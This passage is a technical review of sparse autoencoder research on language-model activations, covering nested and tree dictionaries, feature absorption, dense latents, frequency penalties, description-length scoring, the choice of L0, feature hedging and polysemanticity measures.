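An SAE with nested dictionaries reconstructs its input slightly less accurately than an ordinary SAE, and training one with five dictionaries takes about 50 percent longer. The loss in accuracy is not surprising, because absorption is one way an ordinary SAE gets a good reconstruction from few latents.

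Scoring by description length would rank the wrong one of these two SAEs higher. Both have the same width and L0, so each takes about 760 bits per token if strengths take 7 bits each and the active latents are sent as an unordered set. BatchTopK then scores better because its error is smaller. A hierarchical code might shorten the Matryoshka description, since many of its specific latents should fire only alongside general ones, but the code would still have to send a strength for every extra general latent. This would be fairly simple to measure. Three members of the SAEBench team explored an evaluation based on description length, but it is not among the eight evaluations the team published.

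Karvonen and colleagues' larger comparison confirms the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. Absorption got worse in every design as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Higher L0 reduced absorption, and ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption. Matryoshka SAEs did best overall at an L0 of 40 to 200, but above 200 they were often no better than the others. The scores followed different patterns on Pythia-160m, possibly because such a small model does not represent spelling well.

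Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has weakened. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two tests that remove the latents for a concept and check whether only that concept is affected. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that both are unreliable at their standard settings. When the tests remove 500 latents, for example, the scores fall as the SAE trains, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin, who also led the original work on absorption, recommends against using either test. He did not check the absorption score, because it diagnoses a single fault and does not measure overall quality.

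A dictionary with low absorption can still be poor in other respects. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, two-thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four designs on this data and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka 0.31.

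Those figures are weaker evidence about the nested loss than they seem. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues use BatchTopK to select latents, and plain BatchTopK scored only 0.32. The gap between those two was larger with 100 active latents, at 0.49 against 0.38. The match is also an average over all features, most of which are not general parents, so it can fall even if the parent latents improve. Still, the nested loss did not improve overall feature recovery on data with a known hierarchy.

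*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss keeps the early latents general but does not ensure that training finds the same useful latents in another run or at another sparsity.

### Trees of latents

Matryoshka SAEs encourage a hierarchy without specifying which latent belongs under which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent a parent and lets it fire only if the parent does. Ayonrinde and colleagues had proposed this kind of tree, so their hierarchical code fits it directly.

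Tree SAEs are trained with a loss similar to the Matryoshka one. The latents form several levels, and each level must reconstruct well together with the levels above it. Training also moves dead latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or exceed the best existing designs on absorption, splitting and reconstruction at many sizes. They describe the scaling results as comparable to those of Matryoshka SAEs, so the main gain seems to be the explicit tree.

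They also show that a tree can be wrong even if its latents fire in the right pattern. Earlier work identified a parent and child by checking that the parent fires on nearly all the inputs where the child does. A latent that fires on 20 percent of tokens passes this test as the parent of many unrelated latents. In another case, a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", appeared to be the parent of a latent for political words like "Republican". It fired on those words, but only weakly and for no apparent reason.

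Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with it. The political latent fails this test because the direction for times has little to do with politics.

The same example shows a possible loophole in the tree's firing rule. A child can fire even when its parent fires very weakly, so the rule alone prevents the parent from falling completely silent but still allows partial absorption, in which the child could carry most of the parent's direction. The loss at each level discourages this, because the parent's level has to reconstruct the input without the child. A hierarchical code would not prevent it, because it counts a weak parent as active and encodes its strength at the same precision as a strong parent's.

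## Latents that fire on a large share of inputs

Absorption makes general latents fire less often than they should, but some other latents fire so often that researchers suspect a fault. These *dense latents* are usually defined as firing on more than 10 percent of tokens. The average latent in Bloom's GPT-2 SAE fires on 0.26 percent.

A few dense latents hardly change L0, even if they account for much of the reconstruction. Researchers disagree about whether these latents are by-products of training or correspond to information that the network represents on nearly every input. At the same L0, the entropy formula gives dense latents a shorter description length than sparse ones.

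### What an average hides

L0 is the sum of the firing rates of all the latents. One latent that fires on every token adds 1 to L0, and a thousand latents that each fire on one token in a thousand together also add 1. Suppose an SAE has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and ten of its latents are always active. The other 24,990 supply the remaining 55, so nearly the whole dictionary looks very sparse. But the ten dense latents may carry much of the variance in the activations. In the worst case, they rebuild most of each activation in a way that nobody can interpret, and the sparse latents only fill in details.

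Training under an L0 penalty does little to prevent latents from firing on a large share of inputs, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025. Averaged over a batch of tokens, the penalty is proportional to the latents' mean firing rate, so it doesn't depend on how the rates are spread. A dense latent that reduces the reconstruction error can persist as long as other latents fire less often to compensate. The same is true under the TopK rule, which fixes only the average firing rate.

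SAEs with the same L0 can therefore have very different firing rates. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three designs at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.24 percent of tokens in g-SAEs, which use gradients from the language model, 0.43 percent in TopK SAEs, and 1.10 percent in end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. The g-SAEs had the lowest median but also the most latents firing on over 10 percent of tokens, so the median, like L0, does not reveal dense latents.

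In June 2024, Anthropic counted the latents that fired often in several SAEs. The comparison included Gated SAEs, which use separate computations to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 0.1% of tokens | Latents above 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 8,076 | 261 |
| TopK | 20 | 2,855 | 54 |
| Gated | 37 | 4,998 | 8 |
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 38 | 360 | 13 |

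Anthropic concluded that both newer designs have more dense latents than the standard one. For the Gated SAE, this is true at the 0.1 percent threshold but not at 1 percent, where it has 8 dense latents and the standard SAE has 13. A count at one threshold can be misleading too, so it's safer to report the whole distribution of firing frequencies alongside L0.

Reporting how much of L0 the dense latents account for also helps. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own threshold and stays at zero below it. They found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have more latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do, but that these make up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary with 131,000 latents. That allows for up to 78 dense latents. If 78 latents fired on 30 percent of tokens on average,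 they would add 23 to L0, which is over a third of an L0 of 65.

### Dense latents as a fault of training

An SAE could learn the k directions that explain the most variance, as principal component analysis does, rather than sparse structure. With a small k, this reconstructs badly. But GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions, so as k approaches 768, a fixed set of k directions captures nearly all the variance, and choosing different latents for each token gains little.

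Gao and colleagues looked for solutions with many dense latents in GPT-2 small by measuring the average firing rate of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. These solutions began to appear at around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512, where several regular trends in their results also broke down. Reconstruction error became much less sensitive to dictionary width, and single latents became worse at predicting known properties of the text. Removing one latent now affected more than a few of the model's predictions, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

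One automatic measure of interpretability describes a latent by short patterns of tokens and checks how well these patterns predict whether the latent fires. SAEs with 2,048 latents and k = 512 scored well on it, even though their average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. A pattern that matches nearly every token easily predicts when a very dense latent fires. Because the measure ignores how strongly the latent fires, such a pattern scores well while explaining almost nothing.

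These results come from far outside the usual L0 range of 20 to 200, so they don't show that dense latents in ordinary SAEs are also principal components. In Anthropic's comparison, which covers more typical settings, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens at k = 100, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. At k = 20, even the densest latents seemed acceptable. Anthropic recommended aiming for lower L0 instead of giving up TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that dense JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable than others, and that the problem eases as the SAE becomes sparser.

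The training penalty probably matters too. An L1 penalty increases with how strongly a latent fires, so it is especially large for a latent that fires strongly on most tokens. In the forum discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the researchers behind the design guessed that switching to an L1 penalty would remove the dense latents, but had not tried it. The switch also makes reconstruction worse at a given L0.

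### Dense latents as features

Some information might be relevant to nearly every token. For instance, a token's position in the sentence helps a language model predict a full stop. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents represent information of this kind. Rajamanoharan is a co-author, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap.

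Their main experiment tests whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can reach. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents in the new SAE, while the control still had many. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

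This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that they depend on a set of features. If dense latents were merely a convenient way to reconstruct high-variance directions, removing those directions would also stop new ones from forming. The control probably removed less variance, since its latents fired less often, and a control matched for variance would have been more informative. Layer 25 is also an unusual choice because it is the model's last layer, and the number of dense latents is fairly steady through the middle of the model but rises in the last two layers.

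Sun and colleagues found evidence that partly counters the variance explanation. In the SAEs they studied, one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents do not lie mainly within the first five principal components. Changing L0 or the width neither removed the aligned pair nor added many more. So at ordinary sparsity, most dense latents do not correspond to the largest principal components.

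Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues give each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

where e is a latent's encoder direction, d its decoder direction and cos their cosine similarity. The score approaches 1 when another latent is nearly opposite in both respects. Identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. They found the same trend in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

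A likely reason is that latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs one latent for each side. Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposite pairs among the densest latents in GPT-2 small, but suspected that optimisation had failed, leaving the less dense latent to cancel stray firings of the other. Cancelling would require both latents to fire at once, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper on dense latents, reports that the two latents in most pairs never fire together. This fits the explanation of one latent for each side much better.

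### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, mostly using Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test for membership | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph latents before layer 10, text latents throughout |
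| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the 10 weakest output directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character | Last layer |
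| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Various layers |

The evidence is strongest for some of the nullspace latents. They look meaningless from the text they fire on, but removing one pair made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales the activation before the output. This suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to control its confidence. A large component in that direction hardly affects the output directly, but it shrinks everything else when the activation is rescaled. Removing other nullspace latents had little effect, and their role is still unclear.

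Context-binding latents seem to change meaning from text to text. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seems to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separates healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and had another language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the judgement was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. Steering therefore had a recognisable effect within a text, but the latents showed no consistent meaning across texts, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning too abstract for the judging model to detect.

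If these latents change meaning with the text, a person cannot learn a latent's meaning once and apply it everywhere. This undermines the reason for requiring independent additivity, even though the decoder is still linear.

One of the remaining classes consists of latents that align with the first principal component, which Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret. At layer 25, nullspace latents account for 40 percent of the dense latents and alphabet latents for 20 percent. Overall, Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

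Even if a dense subspace is real, its latents may not be the right units. According to the workshop paper, the subspace stays much the same when training starts from a different random seed, but the individual latents change. If many dense features are present at once, a mixture of them can reconstruct the activation as well as the features themselves, and sparsity does little to favor the features over the mixture. The title of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is therefore stronger than its evidence. The experiments support the presence of dense information in the activations, but a single dense latent may still be an arbitrary mixture.

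Gao and colleagues also found interpretable dense latents in GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One is active on about 40 percent of tokens and fires more strongly as the text goes on, while the other is active on about 35 percent and fires more strongly near the beginning. They also found a latent for repetitive text that is active on about 20 percent of tokens, though many of its weaker firings seemed unrelated to repetition.

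Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers, with 30 million latents. It found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including content words, commas and likely ends of sentences, but no opposite pairs. It also argued that splitting should have broken up the dense latents in such a large dictionary, so those that remain probably have some role. The argument has some force, because absorption would lower L0 by silencing a dense latent wherever a more specific one fires. The forum post *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* similarly argues that general latents, such as those for parts of speech, ought to fire often and that ordinary SAEs break them up through absorption, so a dictionary with few dense latents may be missing some that it should have.

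### Penalising high firing rates

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the training penalty. If fᵢ is the firing rate of latent i, an L0 penalty is proportional to the sum of the rates. They replaced it with a penalty proportional to

Σᵢ fᵢ (1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where f₀ sets the rate at which the extra term becomes important. With f₀ at 10 percent, for example, a latent that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens adds 1 percent more than under L0, while one that fires on half of them adds six times as much. Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary L0 term because penalising only the squared rates would push all latents towards the same rate, leaving too few rare ones.

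In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with a plain L0 penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

Whether the latents became easier to understand depends on how one averages their automated interpretability scores. The usual average gives every latent equal weight. Smith and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this average with an imaginary SAE in which most latents represent specific pairs of words and the few others reconstruct the rest of the activation. This SAE gets an excellent average score because the word-pair latents are easy to describe and far outnumber the others. Its L0 would be noticeably high if the activation has thousands of dimensions, but milder versions could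 score well on both L0 and average interpretability.

They therefore also weight each latent's score by how often it fires, which is closer to what a person sees when reading the active latents on a random token. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 latents and an L0 of 60. If 78 uninterpretable latents each fire on 30 percent of tokens and score 0, and the rest score 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the weighted average is 0.49. The rarity of dense latents also limits what one can conclude from random samples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable, but less than 0.06 percent of latents were dense, so a random sample of 100 would have less than a 6 percent chance of including one.

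The frequency penalty had no clear effect on the unweighted average score. On the weighted average, it tended to beat the plain L0 penalty, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The weighted scores of the penalised SAEs improved as L0 rose beyond a certain point, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. They were unsure whether the penalty is an improvement, because it may remove latents that represent something real, or split an uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable.

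A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, raised similar doubts and called the penalty ad hoc. The commenter saw no reason why the spread of firing rates should matter rather than the mean, and noted that the usual sparsity loss at least relates to description length. Someone replied that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed but did not think automated interpretability scores do that.

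Google DeepMind has since used a frequency penalty to train the SAEs and transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which cover Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main penalty keeps L0 near a target, and a second one penalizes latents that fire too often. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the second penalty prevented dense latents from forming. The training also used a Matryoshka loss, which should help general latents to keep firing. This loss and the frequency penalty may work against each other when a feature is both general and very common, such as the presence of a noun.

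### The price of a dense latent

The simple bound on description length uses B + log₂ D bits for each firing, whichever latent fires. The entropy formula uses about H(f) + fB bits per token for a latent that fires at rate f, where H(f) bits encode whether it fires and fB bits encode how strongly. The table uses the figures for Bloom's SAE, with D = 25,000 and B = 7.

| Share of tokens where the latent fires | Bound, bits per token | Entropy, bits per token | Entropy, bits per firing |
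|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.018 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 15.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 100% | 21.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A latent that fires half the time takes 10.8 bits per token under the bound but only 4.5 under the entropy formula. The bound is higher because it sends a full 14.6-bit label with every firing, while an efficient code uses shorter labels for latents that fire more often and no label for one that always fires.

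This affects how the formulas rank whole dictionaries. Each dictionary below has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and its non-dense latents all fire equally often.

| Dictionary | Bound | Entropy, which latents fire | Entropy, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dense latents | 1,405 | 652 | 1,107 |
| Ten latents that always fire | 1,405 | 565 | 1,020 |
| 78 latents that fire on 30% of tokens | 1,405 | 513 | 968 |

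Neither the bound nor L0 distinguishes these dictionaries. The entropy formula gives shorter descriptions for the ones with dense latents, because for a given L0 the total entropy is highest when all latents fire equally often. If all three reconstruct equally well, the dictionary with 78 dense latents has the shortest description. So the commenter's point about description length holds for the simple bound, but under the entropy formula the spread of firing rates matters, in the opposite direction to the frequency penalty.

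At very high L0 the preference becomes stronger. With 512 active latents out of 32,768, encoding which ones are active takes about 3,800 bits and encoding their strengths takes another 3,584. The total is about 7,400 bits, more than the 6,144 needed for a raw GPT-2 activation at the same precision. A fixed set of 512 principal components takes only 4,096 bits, including the signs of their coefficients. Scoring by description length would correctly rule out the sparse dictionary at this L0, but it would favour the principal components, which nobody would expect to be interpretable.

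The entropy formula does discourage splitting a dense latent into copies to reduce the frequency penalty. Suppose training replaces a latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten copies that take turns, each firing on 5 percent. L0 stays at 0.5. With f₀ at 10 percent, the frequency penalty falls from 3 to 0.75, but the entropy formula rises from 4.5 bits to 6.4 because the receiver now has to be told which copy fired. If Smith and colleagues' penalty was splitting dense latents in this way, measuring the entropy before and after might reveal it.

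The bound and the entropy formula also differ on opposite pairs, in which exactly one of two latents fires on every token, each half the time. Such a pair adds 1 to L0 and takes 21.6 bits under the bound, but 9 under the entropy formula, or 4.5 for each latent. One signed number would take 8 bits, because whether one latent fires determines whether the other does.

None of these description lengths depends on what a latent means. GPT-2's latent for late positions fires on about 40 percent of tokens and takes about 3.8 bits under the entropy formula, the same as an uninterpretable latent that fires as often and varies as much in strength. A code that used the order of the tokens could send the position latent in almost no bits, because the receiver can count tokens. But it would also shorten the descriptions of the context-binding latents, which fire in long runs and seem to change meaning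 from one text to the next.

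## Wrong dictionaries that score as well as correct ones

Researchers can't check whether a dense latent in a real language model is a feature or a mixture of several, but on artificial data they choose the features themselves and can compare them with what the SAE learns. In these tests, an SAE with wrong latents can reconstruct the data better than the correct dictionary does at the same L0, so a score based on L0 and distortion ranks the wrong dictionary first. Description length also ranks the wrong dictionary first when the error tolerance is loose.

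Real models need a different test, in which researchers replace part of the language model or the SAE with random numbers and see whether the scores fall. Automated interpretability scores often fall surprisingly little.

### An L0 below the true number of features

Most papers plot error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve, which assumes that no value of L0 is more correct than another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this assumption by setting L0 below the number of features actually present.

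Their smallest experiment has five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present in 40 percent of inputs, so an input has two on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, with no other correlations. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They also trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution. A fractional L0 is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. Training moved this SAE away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction.

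When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature. This could affect a great many latents in a language model, since most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

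A larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features present in each input. The SAE recovered all 50 at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18 it mixed some features but still learned many correct latents, while at 5 every latent was a mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built the correct dictionary by hand and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the eleven features, whereas a mixed latent also adds a little of the features that usually occur with its main one.

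In a small example from the proof, feature A is present alone in 40 percent of inputs, A and B are present together in another 40 percent, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With correct latents, the SAE misses B whenever both are present, so the expected squared error is 0.4. Tilting the latent for A towards B, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, makes A alone harder to reconstruct but lowers the expected error to 0.15. A dictionary outside the family compared in the proof, with one latent for A and one for the sum of A and B, has zero error. This is the absorbed dictionary again, so a low L0 encourages both tilted latents and absorption.

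A second proof covers any number of features. It shows that if some inputs contain more features than the SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so small training steps lead away from it.

Counting bits doesn't change the ranking at an L0 of 5. Both dictionaries have 50 latents, so at 7 bits per strength each takes about 56 bits per input, and the trained SAE has the lower error. If the tolerance is 2.73, the correct dictionary needs more than five active latents and therefore a longer message. When the tolerance is close to zero, the correct dictionary has the shorter message, because it reconstructs everything with 11 active latents, or about 112 bits, while a mixed dictionary would need more latents to correct for what it wrongly adds. Description length can therefore identify the correct dictionary only when the tolerance requires nearly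 perfect reconstruction, which SAEs for language models don't achieve.

### Looking for the right L0

If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions are no longer perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to detect mixing without knowing the true features. They take the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions, ignore its sign, and average:

c = average over pairs i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

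On the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result, and their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, even though it was not set to that value.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents also worked best near 200. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this estimate is correct, most of them mix features.

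Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are cautious about the measure. In layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum is so broad that c can rule out a low L0 but can't identify the best one. The right L0 also depends on width, and was 7.6 with 25 latents for the 50 artificial features. A single L0 may not suit a whole dictionary, since some latents in Gemma seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to fire too often. Related features in a language model may also point in similar directions, and artificial data with perpendicular features can't settle whether they do. If they do, the dictionary with the lowest c is not the most faithful one.

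It seems safer to start training with L0 too high. An SAE that started at 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many mixed latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs with nearly the same error. They are right about that procedure, because fixing both width and error leaves L0 little room to vary. One could compare different values of L0 using a code that also transmits the remaining error, like Ramírez and Sapiro's, but would first have to decide how many digits of each activation to send.

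### Too few latents

The same kind of mixing appears when a dictionary has too few latents, even if enough of them are allowed to fire. *Feature Hedging*, named for this effect, starts with two features, A and B, and an SAE with a single latent. The latent should represent A, the more common feature, and ignore B. Whether it does depends on how A and B occur together.

| Relation of B to A | Chance of B when A is present | Chance of B when A is absent | Best amount of B in the latent | What training produced |
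|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A plus some B |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | A plus some B, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some B |

The fourth column follows from ordinary regression. The error is smallest when the SAE's bias vector b contains the average amount of B present without A, so that the latent supplies only the difference between the chances of B with and without A. The experiment matched this in the independent case, where b contained B at a strength of 0.2.

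Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging. Matryoshka SAEs hedge too, because their inner dictionaries are narrow. *Feature Hedging* gives the inner dictionaries less weight, counting each one's error about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one's. On Gemma 2 2B, this improved results for splitting and for probes with few latents, and absorption stayed low.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the paper adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and trains it on another 250 million tokens, alongside a copy without the new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. The paper subtracts the change along random directions to allow for noise. The remaining change was positive at every width from 128 to 65,536, though much smaller in wide dictionaries. One new latent fired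 on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

That example fits hedging well, but the small positive values at large widths are harder to interpret. New latents learn directions in which activations vary a lot, so almost any change to an old latent will align with those directions more than with random ones.

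### What it costs to keep concepts apart

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* adds a measure of mixing to L0 and error. A latent is *polysemantic* if it mixes several concepts and *monosemantic* if it represents one. For m latents with directions dᵢ and true concepts with directions vⱼ, the measure is

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ))

A latent that points along one concept adds nothing to the sum. One that combines two perpendicular concepts equally adds a half, and one that combines three adds two thirds. P does not measure coverage, so a dictionary in which every latent represents the same concept gets a perfect score of zero.

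The goal in the paper is to find the lowest L0 that keeps the error below one limit and P below another. Its first theorem is that tightening the limit on P never lowers this L0, or the lowest error at a given L0. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. For the same reason, it would hold for a limit on anything else, including something meaningless like the first entry of each decoder direction. It doesn't show that separating concepts raises L0 or error in any particular case.

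A second result does give a price, under much stronger assumptions. Concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either on or off. The SAE has no bias vector, and each latent adds whole concepts to the reconstruction. For a monosemantic dictionary that never adds an absent concept or the same one twice,

L0 + error = average number of concepts present

Each active latent supplies one concept and removes exactly one unit of squared error, so whatever L0 gains, the error loses.

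Suppose that two concepts always occur together, in 20 percent of inputs, so that the average number of concepts present is 0.4. The last column gives the on-off entropy with a separate code. Strengths take no bits because they don't vary.

| Dictionary | L0 | Error | Sum | P | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, for one of the concepts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Two latents, one for each concept | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.44 |
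| One latent, for both concepts | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Keeping the concepts apart raises either L0 or the error by 0.2. With a separate code for each latent, it also doubles the number of bits. With a joint code, the second latent adds no bits, so the two dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly both take 0.72 bits.

It's also debatable whether the merged latent is wrong. The two concepts always appear together in the activations, so nobody could work out from the activations which two directions make up the sum. P counts the latent as a mixture because whoever generated the data knows there were two concepts.

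The first theorem holds for any measure of length, so it carries over to bits, but the identity does not. A concept that is present with probability p adds p to L0 but H(p) to the description length. Leaving out a concept present in 20 percent of inputs saves 3.6 bits for each unit of added error, while leaving out one present in 1 percent saves 8.1. Under L0, leaving out any concept saves one unit of L0 for each unit of added error. A limit on bits therefore favors leaving out rare concepts more than a limit on L0 does.

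### Whether correlation is to blame

The paper also disagrees with *Feature Hedging* about the cause of mixing, which it attributes to concepts occurring together rather than to correlation. It considers three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE with two latents. If the best monosemantic dictionary represents j and k, replacing the latent for j with one for i and j together lowers the error when

p(i and j) > p(j without i)

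Merging improves the score if i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60 percent of inputs meet this condition, so the concepts don't have to be correlated.

For rare features the distinction hardly matters. If i is present in 1 percent of all inputs but in more than half of those with j, it is over 50 times as common with j as in general, so the two are very strongly correlated. The threshold of one half also comes from the assumption that latents add whole concepts. Trained SAEs can tilt a direction slightly, and they mix features that are much more weakly correlated.

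The missing bias vector b probably explains the rest of the disagreement. Without b, a latent for A can reduce the error by including some of any otherwise omitted feature that sometimes occurs with A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's general proof also has no bias, and it implies a positive amount of mixing even for independent features. Their trained SAEs, which have a bias, showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. When b supplies the omitted feature's average amount, mixing that feature into the latent for A reduces the error only if the feature is correlated with A.

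The paper concludes that reducing polysemanticity without a higher L0 or error requires changing the training data rather than the SAE. This follows within its model, where the best possible SAE is already polysemantic, but not for SAEs that training has left worse than the best possible one. Separating the concepts may also be worth a somewhat higher L0. In a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be perpendicular, trained TopK SAEs showed the same trade-off between L0, error and P.

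### Do interpretability scores measure mixing?

Calculating P requires a list of the true concepts, so researchers who study real language models use other scores instead. The paper tests nine of them on published SAEs for Gemma from Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. It also announces results for GPT-2, but its tables and plots cover only Gemma.

The main test uses pairs of SAEs in which one SAE's L0 and error are both at least as low as the other's. According to the paper, a score that tracks mixing should rate the SAE with the lower L0 and error as more polysemantic. The table shows how often five of the scores did the opposite, with 0.5 expected by chance.

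| Score | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge through latents) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Probes with few latents | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Automated interpretability came last of the nine measures, although it takes by far the most compute. The paper suggests that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

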